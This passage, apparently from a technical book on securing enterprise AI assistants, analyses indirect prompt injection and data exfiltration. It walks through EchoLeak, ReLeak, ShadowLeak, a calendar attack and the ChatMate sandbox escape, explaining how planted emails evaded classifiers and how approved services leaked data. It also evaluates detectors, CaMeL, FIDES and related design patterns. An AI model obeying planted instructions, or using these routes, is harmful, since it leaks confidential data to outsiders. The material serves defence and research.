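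The experimental results are harder to use. In one case study, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns, but the preprint doesn't name the target model. Its graph of leakage over successive questions is an illustration not based on measured data. The introduction reports that the detector catches 96% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the results table gives 75%.

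The threat model also has a gap. It assumes that the attacker has no permission to read the secret, yet the model can use the secret to answer him. Balashov and colleagues say that retrieval should return nothing in this situation. If the filter works and nobody has trained the model on the secret, no question will reveal anything about it.

They propose several defences besides stricter retrieval:

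- The application labels sensitive passages and redacts them from answers.
- It refuses to combine an outsider's email with internal files in one query.
- A second model inspects the answers. In a simulation it flagged 88% of the unauthorised tokens, which left 12% to get through.
- Developers retrain the model on successful attacks. After training on 30 of them, it resisted 25, but new variants still worked.

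The combined defences prevented "complete" extraction in more than 95% of attack conversations, though some of those conversations may still have leaked part of the information. None of these percentages can predict how a current assistant would perform. The reasoning still applies to any assistant whose context contains something the user is not allowed to read, because a user who cannot get it by asking directly can still try many indirect questions.

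### Working out a secret from permitted answers

Permission filters don't help when each answer is allowed but the combination reveals a secret. Suppose a firm lets team leaders see average salaries but not individual ones. A team leader asks for the average salary of five people and gets 62,000. He then asks for the average without one of them, Maria, and gets 60,000. From these two answers he can calculate that Maria earns 70,000.

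- Total for all five: 5 × 62,000 = 310,000
- Total without Maria: 4 × 60,000 = 240,000
- Maria's salary: 310,000 − 240,000 = 70,000

He can get the same result without naming Maria. If she joins the team in June, he can compare the averages for May and June, provided that nobody else's pay changes.

The database should calculate the averages and send the model only the results. If the model receives the five salaries to calculate the average itself, the team leader can try to get it to list them.

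The most obvious limit is a minimum group size, but a minimum of four would not block this pair of questions. A minimum of five would, but a user could still apply the same method to groups of 30 and 29. A better rule is to refuse an average if the group differs from an earlier one by only a few people. The application then has to store everyone's questions, since two team leaders could compare answers, and it may refuse an innocent question because of what a colleague asked last week. Publishing a fixed set of averages once a year is simpler but less flexible.

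Rounding helps a little. If the firm rounds both averages to the nearest 1,000, the team leader can conclude only that Maria earns between 65,500 and 74,500.

Differential privacy gives a more general guarantee by adding random noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of the salary table that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the process that produces the answer. For every set of possible answers *R*, the process must satisfy:

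Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *R*]

Changing one person's salary can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee.

Averages over smaller groups need more noise to hide one person's salary. Suppose salaries range from 0 to 100,000. One person can change the average of five by up to 20,000, so at ε = 1 the standard method (Laplace noise) produces a typical error of 20,000. That hides Maria's salary but makes the average useless. Across all 2,000 employees, one person can change the average by at most 50, so the typical error is only 50.

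Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the team leader asks for the same average 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, averaging the replies cuts the error to about a tenth. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 100 answers at ε = 1 total 100. The firm has to set a limit on the total and refuse further questions once people reach it, or return the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats a question.

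Applying this to documents is harder because the answer is text, not a number. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists methods that add noise to words, names, the search or the generated text, and reports that privacy defences commonly make answers less useful, slower or less well sourced. Liu and colleagues describe one system that answers hundreds of questions at a total ε of about 10, where adding up the ε for each question would give about 1,000. It does so by permanently removing each document from the search once that document's privacy budget runs out. Another system, which adds noise while the model writes, failed to produce usable text at very strict privacy settings.

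The guarantee also covers only the unit the developers chose. If they protect individual documents and 40 emails mention the same acquisition, hiding the influence of any one email won't hide the acquisition. For the firm, differential privacy makes the most sense for statistics about large groups. Confidential documents still need a filter that keeps them out of the model's context.

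## Tracing attacks through content the model reads

A correct permission filter stops the warehouse worker from reading his manager's salary. It doesn't stop an outsider whose email steers the purchasing manager's assistant, because the assistant collects the data under her permissions. An indirect prompt injection against company data has five stages:

1. The attacker places text where the assistant may find it.
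2. The assistant retrieves the text while answering an employee's question.
3. The model obeys the instructions in the text.
4. The assistant collects private data that the employee is entitled to see.
5. The data reaches a place where the attacker can read it.

The theft fails if any stage fails. The lethal trifecta is the set of conditions that make such a theft possible. An investigator can use the stages to work out which check should have stopped the theft.

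### What the attacker needs at each stage

An attacker needs only an employee's email address to place text in a mailbox, not an account at the firm or access to the assistant. Mail filters screen mainly for malware, known frauds and suspicious senders, so a polite message in plain text is likely to get through. The firm can keep junk mail and unreviewed supplier uploads out of the assistant's index, but it can't stop accepting mail from outsiders.

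The search then has to return the attacker's text. It picks passages whose embeddings are close to the question's, so a short email on one subject will match few questions. To match more, the attacker can guess what employees will ask or cover many subjects in one message. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, suggest that an application should answer from internal sources by default and include outside content only when the user explicitly asks for it. That would work well for questions about the firm's holiday policy, but it would be a nuisance for the purchasing manager, since much of what she asks about comes from suppliers.

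Once the text is in the context, the attack works only if the model follows it. Classifiers and model training make this less likely but don't rule it out.

The attacker can collect the data without breaking in. They can take whatever the employee's permissions and the assistant's tools allow, so the narrow tokens described earlier limit the loss.

Finally, the attacker needs an outbound channel. Ordinary code can reliably block this stage because it can refuse a request to an unknown server regardless of what the model has written.

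Suppose an attacker sends the same email to all 2,000 employees of a hypothetical company. Over a month, one employee in five asks a question that retrieves it, and the model follows the email's instructions in one of every 20 of those cases. If an outbound channel is open, the attacker can expect data from 20 employees (2,000 × 0.2 × 0.05). A classifier that removes 95% of the emails reduces this to one employee, but that employee might have access to personnel records. If every outbound channel is closed, the attacker gets no data, even when the classifier removes none of the emails.

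### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it after spending about three months reverse engineering Copilot (Fortune, 2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account. Only a company's employees can use its Copilot, but an outside attacker can email one of them. The attack works when she asks Copilot ordinary questions, even if she never opens the email.

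The researchers wanted Copilot to retrieve their email whatever the user asked about. They made the email long, expecting the search to split it into passages. Each section had a heading on a common workplace subject, such as leave or onboarding, and repeated the same instructions. This made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

Software that looks for repeated passages could catch this version, but an attacker could vary the text. In a separate test with an OpenAI embedding model, the researchers found that slightly garbling a text could greatly change its embedding, although they expected a language model to understand the garbled text just as well. They didn't use this against Copilot because they didn't know which embedding model it used.

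Microsoft used a classifier to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. The classifier missed the email because it was worded as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI system. Ravia says developers lack good collections of real injections for training such classifiers.

Copilot's context could contain the employee's chat history and files retrieved for her. She was allowed to read all of it, so the permission filter did not block it. The planted instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information and put it in a web address.

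The next check was meant to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the employee could click them. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, and Microsoft's code didn't recognise Markdown links that put the address at the end of the text, like a footnote. At this point the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

The code had the same gap for images, which load automatically, so the attack no longer needed a click. Microsoft had one more safeguard, a content security policy, which is a set of rules that a web page gives the browser. Here the rules listed the addresses from which the browser could load images, and the attacker's server wasn't among them.

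The researchers got around that by using an approved Microsoft address. The list of approved addresses had 29 different entries, and 11 of them were wildcards covering every address under a domain. The researchers searched the approved services for one that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They found another in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data.

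The employee would have seen little more than a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to cite it, so Copilot's answer didn't show that an outsider's message had influenced it.

Each failed safeguard covered less than Microsoft needed. The classifier missed instructions that seemed meant for a person, and the link filter missed links written in some notations. The browser checked where it was sending the request, but could not control where Teams would send the next one.

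Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data from elsewhere in its context without the user's consent. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. Ravia argues that a narrower name than "prompt injection" will help developers build narrower defences, as naming the stack overflow helped programmers develop a specific protection against it. But honest emails also refer to information outside themselves. A supplier might ask the purchasing manager to compare a quote with last year's contract, and a guard that blocked every such reference would interfere with her work. Aim sold a guard based on this idea, so it had a commercial interest in the new category.

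Aim reported the flaws to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began fixing them in the spring, completed the fix on its own servers in May, and published its advisory on 11 June. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. He also says that, as far as the researchers know, administrators could not have prevented the attack by changing a setting, so customers had to rely on Microsoft's fix.

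### ReLeak

In 2026, after Cato Networks had bought Aim, the same team found three more ways to get data out of Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), Cato's own report of 3 December, describes all three as zero-click. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. As in EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that got past Microsoft's injection protections, but the data left by different routes.

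| What carried the data | What contacted the attacker's server | CVE number | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address of an image in the answer | Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| A link in a generated file | Microsoft's background services | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | Copilot's code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

The image attack was the closest to EchoLeak, but it used Bing instead of Teams. Bing was already on Copilot's list of approved image addresses in 2025. SearchLeak had also sent data out through Bing. Varonis published that attack in June 2026, weeks before Cato reported its findings. The fix for the Teams route had left in place another approved service that could forward a request.

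In the file attack, Copilot created a document containing a link with confidential data in its address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's background services opened the link, even if the chat had already ended. A content security policy couldn't block this request because it didn't come from the employee's browser.

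This changes the hypothetical firm's map, in which the third outbound channel was a file saved in a shared folder. Such a file helps an attacker who can open the folder, but ReLeak worked without giving the attacker access to the file. If a background service opens links in the firm's files, a spreadsheet in the purchasing manager's private folder can leak data too. In that case, even if the firm blocked outside images and links in answers and saved nothing in shared folders, three of the original nine paths would stay open, one from each source.

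The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, which separates them from other systems. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. The researchers found ways around the block and sent confidential data straight to an outside server.

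Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the last patch came at least 87 days after the reports. Researchers demonstrated each attack route separately but did not run all three together. Cato said it knew of no affected customers. When Infosecurity Magazine covered the report, only the sandbox flaw had a public CVE record, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Outsiders therefore had little evidence of the other two flaws besides Cato's account.

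Cato concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI applications, and finding new flaws doesn't prove that the old fixes failed. But the criticism is fair about Bing, because after EchoLeak Microsoft had good reason to check every approved address for the same weakness.

### Channels that bypass the employee's browser

An attacker doesn't always need a server to receive stolen data. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Miggo described an attack on Google's Gemini that used only the calendar. The attacker sent an employee an invitation with instructions in its description. When she asked Gemini about her schedule, it read the invitation, summarised her private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that event.

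No list of approved addresses would have stopped this attack, because the data never left the calendar service. The failure was in the control over who could read an item the assistant created. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it. This was also a researchers' demonstration, and no theft by this method is publicly known.

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent searches many sources to prepare a report, and these can include a user's mailbox. Radware (2025) demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak, in which a planted email could make the agent send sensitive information to an outsider. The data left from OpenAI's servers without crossing the network of the user's company, so the company's firewall and network logs would not have shown it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told Radware about the fix on 3 September. Radware's announcement mentions no actual theft.

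After an attack like this, a customer may have no record of the request that carried the data, and the EchoLeak attack even hid the source of the model's answer. The best evidence is in the vendor's server logs, so a statement that nobody has exploited a flaw is reassuring only if someone with access to those logs has checked them.

### ChatMate

Fiehler (2026), in *Phantom Keystrokes*, gives the security company Rubrik's account of ChatMate, which combined a planted document with a flaw in cloud infrastructure. Fiehler does not name the assistant, but SiliconANGLE identifies it as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack went as follows:

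1. An employee uploaded a Word document that contained invisible instructions, written in white text on a white background.
2. The assistant followed them and ran the attacker's code in its sandbox.
3. The code gained higher privileges inside the sandbox.
4. It used a separate flaw in the surrounding cloud infrastructure to break out onto the server underneath.
5. That server had internet access, which the sandbox lacked, so the code could open a two-way connection to the attacker.

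The attacker could then send prompts into the employee's live session and read the answers, using her access to data. He could base each prompt on the previous answer, whereas an attacker using EchoLeak had to decide what to steal before sending the email.

ChatMate combined indirect and direct attacks. The hidden instructions were an indirect attack, because they depended on the model running the code. Breaking out of the sandbox was a direct attack on the infrastructure and no longer depended on what the model did. Once the attacker was sending prompts as the employee, the attack was indirect again.

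A better injection detector might have stopped this attack at the start, but the sandbox would still have let any malicious code escape. Repairing the infrastructure would have kept the code inside the sandbox without stopping the model from following the document's instructions. A company needs both fixes, and different teams may be responsible for the model and the servers.

Researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs demonstrated the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw before Rubrik disclosed it. Rubrik told SiliconANGLE that the escape potentially exposed files in SharePoint and OneDrive. According to the researcher's announcement, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026), the flaw is numbered CVE-2026-32193 and rated critical, and Microsoft awarded $48,000 for it. Fiehler reports no use of ChatMate by real attackers.

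### Choosing what to block

In these cases, data got out, or could have, through Teams, Bing, a file processor, a calendar, a sandbox and an AI company's own servers. Blocking one address or one link format did not close the other routes, and most of them were services the customer already trusted.

Reddy and Gujral list defences against each step of EchoLeak. They expect strict browser rules, controlled image fetching and human review to stop the automatic leak, but they don't expect labels on outside text to stop it on their own. They ran no experiments and argue only from how the defences should work. Their argument also depends on the details of each defence. EchoLeak got past an existing browser rule because an approved service could forward the request.

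A company should therefore start by checking whether each service that handles the assistant's output can contact an address the model has chosen or show the output to somebody outside the company. A service that can do either is an outbound channel, whoever owns it.

### Rendering rules

It is safer for an application to convert an answer into a structured document and display only the elements on a short list, such as paragraphs, headings and tables, than to search the answer for forbidden links and remove them. EchoLeak shows how easily a search misses links written in an unusual notation.

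An application can link to sources without having the model write web addresses. It can number the retrieved documents and let the model cite a number, which ordinary code then looks up to create the link. If an attacker's instructions make the model write a web address, the employee sees it as plain text. The application should also stop the browser or chat program from turning that text into a link.

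The application can handle images the same way. If the assistant draws a chart, the application can store it and create its address. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a signed image proxy, a server that fetches an image only if its address has a valid, unexpired signature. The model can't calculate the signature, so it can't invent an address the proxy will accept. This protection is lost if the application signs every address the model writes.

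The application has to apply these rules before it displays any part of the answer, which Copilot failed to do in SearchLeak.

To test the rules, the firm can set up a server that records every request. A tester then has a test copy of the assistant produce harmless links and images in every notation its display software supports, each with a different address on that server. The test should cover the website, the mobile app, and any email or chat program that shows answers. If the rules work, no request will arrive while the answer is on screen, and none of the addresses will be clickable.

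### Lists of approved addresses

Owning a domain isn't a good enough reason to approve it. The firm should ask four questions about every address on the list:

- Can it fetch another address named in the request?
- Can it redirect the browser elsewhere?
- Can outsiders publish pages or upload files there?
- Can outsiders see a record of the requests it receives?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, data may be able to leave through the approved address. Wildcards make the questions hard to answer. For example, the SharePoint entry on Copilot's list covered every SharePoint customer's sites, and the attacker could be one of those customers.

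The list should name exact servers and, where possible, exact paths. For the firm's assistant, one server that holds its own icons and charts may be enough. This would remove suppliers' product photos from answers, which is a small loss if employees can still open the original documents.

Some services, such as link previews, need to fetch outside addresses. The firm can keep such a service for links that employees paste themselves and prevent the assistant's page from calling it. If the assistant needs the service, the service should check the destination against its own approved list, and again after every redirect.

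A tester can give each approved service the address of the recording server. Any request that reaches the recording server reveals a forwarding route. The firm should repeat this test when somebody adds an approved address or a vendor changes a service, since an update can add a preview function to an approved server.

### Sandboxes and background services

A sandbox that only analyses files doesn't need the internet. The firm should block its outgoing traffic with a firewall outside the sandbox, where code running inside can't change the settings. The block has to include domain name lookups, because an attacker can run the server that answers lookups for his own domain. A program in the sandbox can then send him data by putting it in the name it looks up, without opening a web page.

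ChatMate also shows the need to limit the underlying server, which should have no general internet access or credentials for other employees' sessions. Starting a fresh sandbox for each task and deleting it afterwards gives malicious code less time to run and less data to access.

If code needs an outside service, the firm can allow only that service through a proxy. The proxy should restrict what the code can send as well as where, because a service that accepts uploads may let the code send data to an attacker's account there.

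A tester can run a harmless program in the sandbox to try to contact the recording server through a web request, a domain name lookup and a package download. All three attempts should fail. ReLeak's sandbox attack showed that documentation is no substitute for this test. The firm should get permission before testing a vendor's product, and should also ask for the vendor's own test results.

Background services, such as malware scanners, search indexers, file converters and thumbnail generators, are harder to find. The application can remove outside addresses from the files it generates, including those in image references, spreadsheet formulas and document properties. The firm can also restrict what the services may contact. If a malware scanner has to open links, the firm could use it only on files that arrive from outside and check the assistant's files with a scanner that doesn't follow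 links.

To test this, the firm can have the assistant create one file of each type, each containing a different recording address. The tester then closes the chat and leaves the files in place for several days. A request that arrives on the second night still counts as a leak, and its address shows which file caused it.

### Sharing defaults

When the assistant creates a file, calendar event or task, only the employee who asked for it should be able to open it. By default, however, many systems give a new file the permissions of its folder, and a calendar may show every event's details to anyone who can view the calendar. These settings suit people who know where they are saving something, but planted instructions can lead an assistant to choose the most exposed place.

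The application's code should therefore set the permissions itself when it creates the item. Calendar events should be private and have no guests. If the employee wants to share the item, the application can ask her for a separate confirmation, as it would for any other sensitive action.

Editing an existing item needs the same care as creating one. An assistant that can't create a shared document may still be able to add a paragraph to one, or change the description of a meeting that a supplier has already accepted. The application should check who can read an item before writing private data to it.

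A tester can ask the assistant to create every type of item it supports, then try to open each one from a colleague's account and from an outsider's. Both attempts should fail. The tester should repeat this in a folder shared with a supplier and in a calendar that outsiders can view, because a test in an employee's private folder would miss the defaults that expose the data.

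## Choosing defences against planted instructions

Closing the outbound channels stops data from leaving, but instructions planted in an email can still make the firm's assistant save false delivery dates or overwrite a spreadsheet. Some applications also need an open channel because their purpose is to send messages to outsiders.

Defences against the planted text itself fall into four groups. A detector screens text before the model reads it. Marking shows the model which text came from outsiders. Training teaches the model to rank instructions by source, or to ignore any that appear in data. A restrictive design limits what the application will do if planted text fools the model anyway. Only restrictive designs offer a guarantee, but they also remove the most features.

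### Detectors and the base rate

A detector is usually a small language model that classifies each email, document or tool result as safe or unsafe. It is commonly trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). A detector is easy to add because it requires no change to the main model.

Detectors are difficult to rely on because attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's assistant processes 1,000,000 items a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious items and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

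- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ 5,010 ≈ 0.2%

Only about one alarm in 500 is real. If staff spent a minute on each, reviewing them would take more than ten people all day. If the application deleted every flagged item, employees would lose 5,000 legitimate items a day. Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless item in 100,000.

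The company can reduce the time people spend on false alarms. For example, the assistant could leave a flagged email out of its answer and say so to the employee, who could then open the email herself. A false alarm would take her a few seconds, and nobody would have to review it.

Some detectors examine the model's behaviour instead of the text. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model calls the same tool again, the instruction to call it probably came from the text, not the user. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails. Both methods need extra model calls.

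A detector may fail on texts unlike those its developers tested. The email used in the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's classifier because it was worded like a request to a person. A stricter detector would catch more emails of this kind, but it would also flag more legitimate requests from suppliers.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting puts markers around text from outsiders, or encodes it, to indicate its source to the model. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. These methods require little more than a few extra tokens.

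Marking untrusted text works only if the model follows the marks, and the models Ye and colleagues tested responded far more to a passage's style than to its label. An attacker can exploit this by writing text that resembles a trusted message, even inside markers that label it untrusted.

*MINE* (2026), which proposes its own filter, compared several defences on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, using an attack designed to get past that filter. The attack succeeded against prompt sandwiching in 16% of cases, and in 40% when the surrounding text was longer. A simple reminder in the prompt was less effective, with the attack succeeding in 61% of cases, and in more than 97% with the longer text.

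MELON and one other defence let few attacks through in the same test because they discarded the text the model needed. The model then answered fewer than one question in ten correctly on the shorter texts, too few for the low attack success rate to be of much use.

### Training models to rank instructions

Model makers train their models to rank instructions by source. Researchers have published training methods, such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, that teach a model to continue its original task when the data contains other instructions. A company that buys access to a commercial model gets whatever training the maker has done, at no extra charge per question, but it can't inspect that training and has to test again whenever the model changes.

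Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attack cases against each of five models working as teams of agents. With no other defence, the attack success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 0% for GPT-5.5. They warn that this does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the attacks were fixed in advance and stronger ones might work. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate, 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's task either.

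Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, under adaptive attack in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have succeeded in about 99% of cases, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Even so, an outsider who can email 2,000 employees can make many attempts.

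### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied what happens when the attacker knows the defence and has plenty of computing power.

The researchers attacked 12 published defences, using the method they thought most likely to work against each. They chose from three automated methods and a public contest with more than 500 participants. They generally kept the test tasks from each defence's original paper, and checked the successful attacks by hand. The table gives the results for the ten defences that concern prompt injection.

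| Defence | Family | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Marking | Over 95% success |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% success |
| MELON | Detector | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |
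| Data Sentinel | Detector | Bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks had made these defences look much stronger, succeeding as little as 1% of the time against the two marking methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The two remaining defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content from a model. Adaptive attacks beat RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100%.

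People were still better attackers than software. On a selected set of scenarios, the contest participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the test tasks differed. They also don't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails would succeed against a real company. When attacking the detectors, the automated search received the detector's score after each attempt. An outsider emailing the firm would get no score, although they might be able to buy the same detector and practise on it. The study shows that a determined attacker can get past these defences, which is reason enough not to rely on any of them alone.

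*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from each response. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary application code checked the model's answers, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

That check was relatively easy because the developers had planted the secrets and knew what to look for. The firm could use a similar check to keep a known password out of answers, but it would be much less reliable for contract terms, which a model can express in many ways.

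### Whether layers help

A company can use several defences so that an attacker has to get past all of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that combining detectors that work on different principles makes evasion harder than improving a single detector would.

The benefit of adding a second detector depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if both miss the same politely worded emails, 10% still get through. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors. A second detector can also add false alarms. In the earlier example, it could raise the daily total from 5,000 to nearly 10,000.

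Layering defences can still be worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks, and each added defence may force a skilled attacker to make more attempts, which the company might notice. But the company should set the assistant's permissions on the assumption that every detector will fail.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* also recommends relying on properties an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. An attacker can reword an email as often as he likes, but it still comes from outside the company, and restrictive designs make use of this.

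### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" proposal, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

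1. The privileged model receives the user's request, but none of the emails or documents. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value, such as a date or an email address.
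4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and the labels against a policy, then allows or denies it. The application can also ask the user for approval.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the firm's assistant to copy the delivery dates from the packaging supplier's latest email into a spreadsheet and save the spreadsheet in the warehouse folder. The email contains hidden instructions to add the contract prices and save the spreadsheet in a folder shared with the supplier.

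Before either model reads the email, the privileged model writes a plan with three steps: get the email, extract the dates and save the file. The hidden instructions therefore can't add a step that reads the contract. The quarantined model reads the instructions and may follow them, but it has no access to the contract or the folders. If the plan requires it to return a list of dates, the worst it can do is return the wrong dates.

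The interpreter then checks the last step against the firm's policy. Suppose the policy bars outsiders from choosing the folder and requires that everyone with access to the folder be allowed to read the contents. The firm treats the sender and recipients of an email as that email's permitted readers.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the warehouse folder | The manager's request | Anyone |
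| Email | The supplier | The manager and the supplier |
| Delivery dates | The supplier's email | The manager and the supplier |

The folder name passes because it came from the manager. The dates fail because the warehouse staff did not receive the email. The application therefore prompts the manager to approve an ordinary request. The firm could add a rule that lets her share delivery dates with the warehouse, but someone would have to write and maintain it.

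The labels matter more if she asks the assistant to save the file in the folder named in the email. The plan still comes from her request, but the folder name comes from the supplier, so the interpreter blocks the step or asks her about it. Willison's dual LLM proposal lacked this check, so an attacker who couldn't change the plan could still change a value it used, such as the address to which the assistant sent a document.

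### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that also uses labels and a quarantined model. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, rather than having to write the whole plan first, and can see trusted results as they arrive. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the planning model's context less trusted or more confidential.

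Anything derived from several sources is labelled untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result, as with the mixed summaries described earlier.

The planner can open a hidden variable when necessary, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy can block any serious action it proposes afterwards. This resembles the rule from Willison and Bista that a model's privileges should drop when it reads an outsider's text. Because FIDES keeps most of that text hidden, the rule doesn't have to restrict the whole session.

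FIDES can also reveal a small part of a hidden text. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to check her last three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The planner can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no to whether there is a request. An attacker could make that answer wrong, but could hardly fit new instructions into it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. The attacker might still create a false meeting, so the firm would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

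### Six design patterns

A company doesn't always need a system as elaborate as CaMeL or FIDES. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
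|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and doesn't read their results | Get the model to choose the wrong action, if he can influence the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outsiders' text | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get his own document misclassified |
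| Dual LLM | The planning model handles the quarantined model's results without seeing them | Corrupt a result, such as an email address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before outsiders' text is read, as in CaMeL | Corrupt a value, unless a policy blocks its use |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes the answer | Influence the earlier step that used the request |

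Map-reduce suits a task such as finding this month's invoices among thousands of files. One model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can end up in the results, but it can't make the application collect other files. Context minimisation is aimed at direct prompt injection, such as a customer trying to get a chatbot to offer a discount.

The patterns work by preventing an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. To answer a question about a database, for example, a model can write the query and the code that analyses the results without reading the rows. This keeps text planted in the database from reaching the model, but it also means the model can't try another query when the results fail to answer the question, because it never sees them.

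### Security and task completion

The main results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and from tests modelled on it. The table compares each design with the same kind of agent without it. Progent, in the third row, checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use.

| Design and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
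|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with o3 | None of the kinds it is meant to stop | 77%, against 84% without it |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | None, against 152 without it | 41% to 59% depending on the application, against 70% to 99% |
| Progent with Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2%, against 25.8% | 27%, against 45% |

The CaMeL figures are from Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original paper. They also report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The FIDES task completion figures are from runs without attacks, while those in the other two rows are from runs under attack.

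The result for FIDES depends on its labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text, and one missing label could let a planted instruction through. The design was more useful with better models, with completion of the travel tasks rising from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1, a model that reasons before answering.

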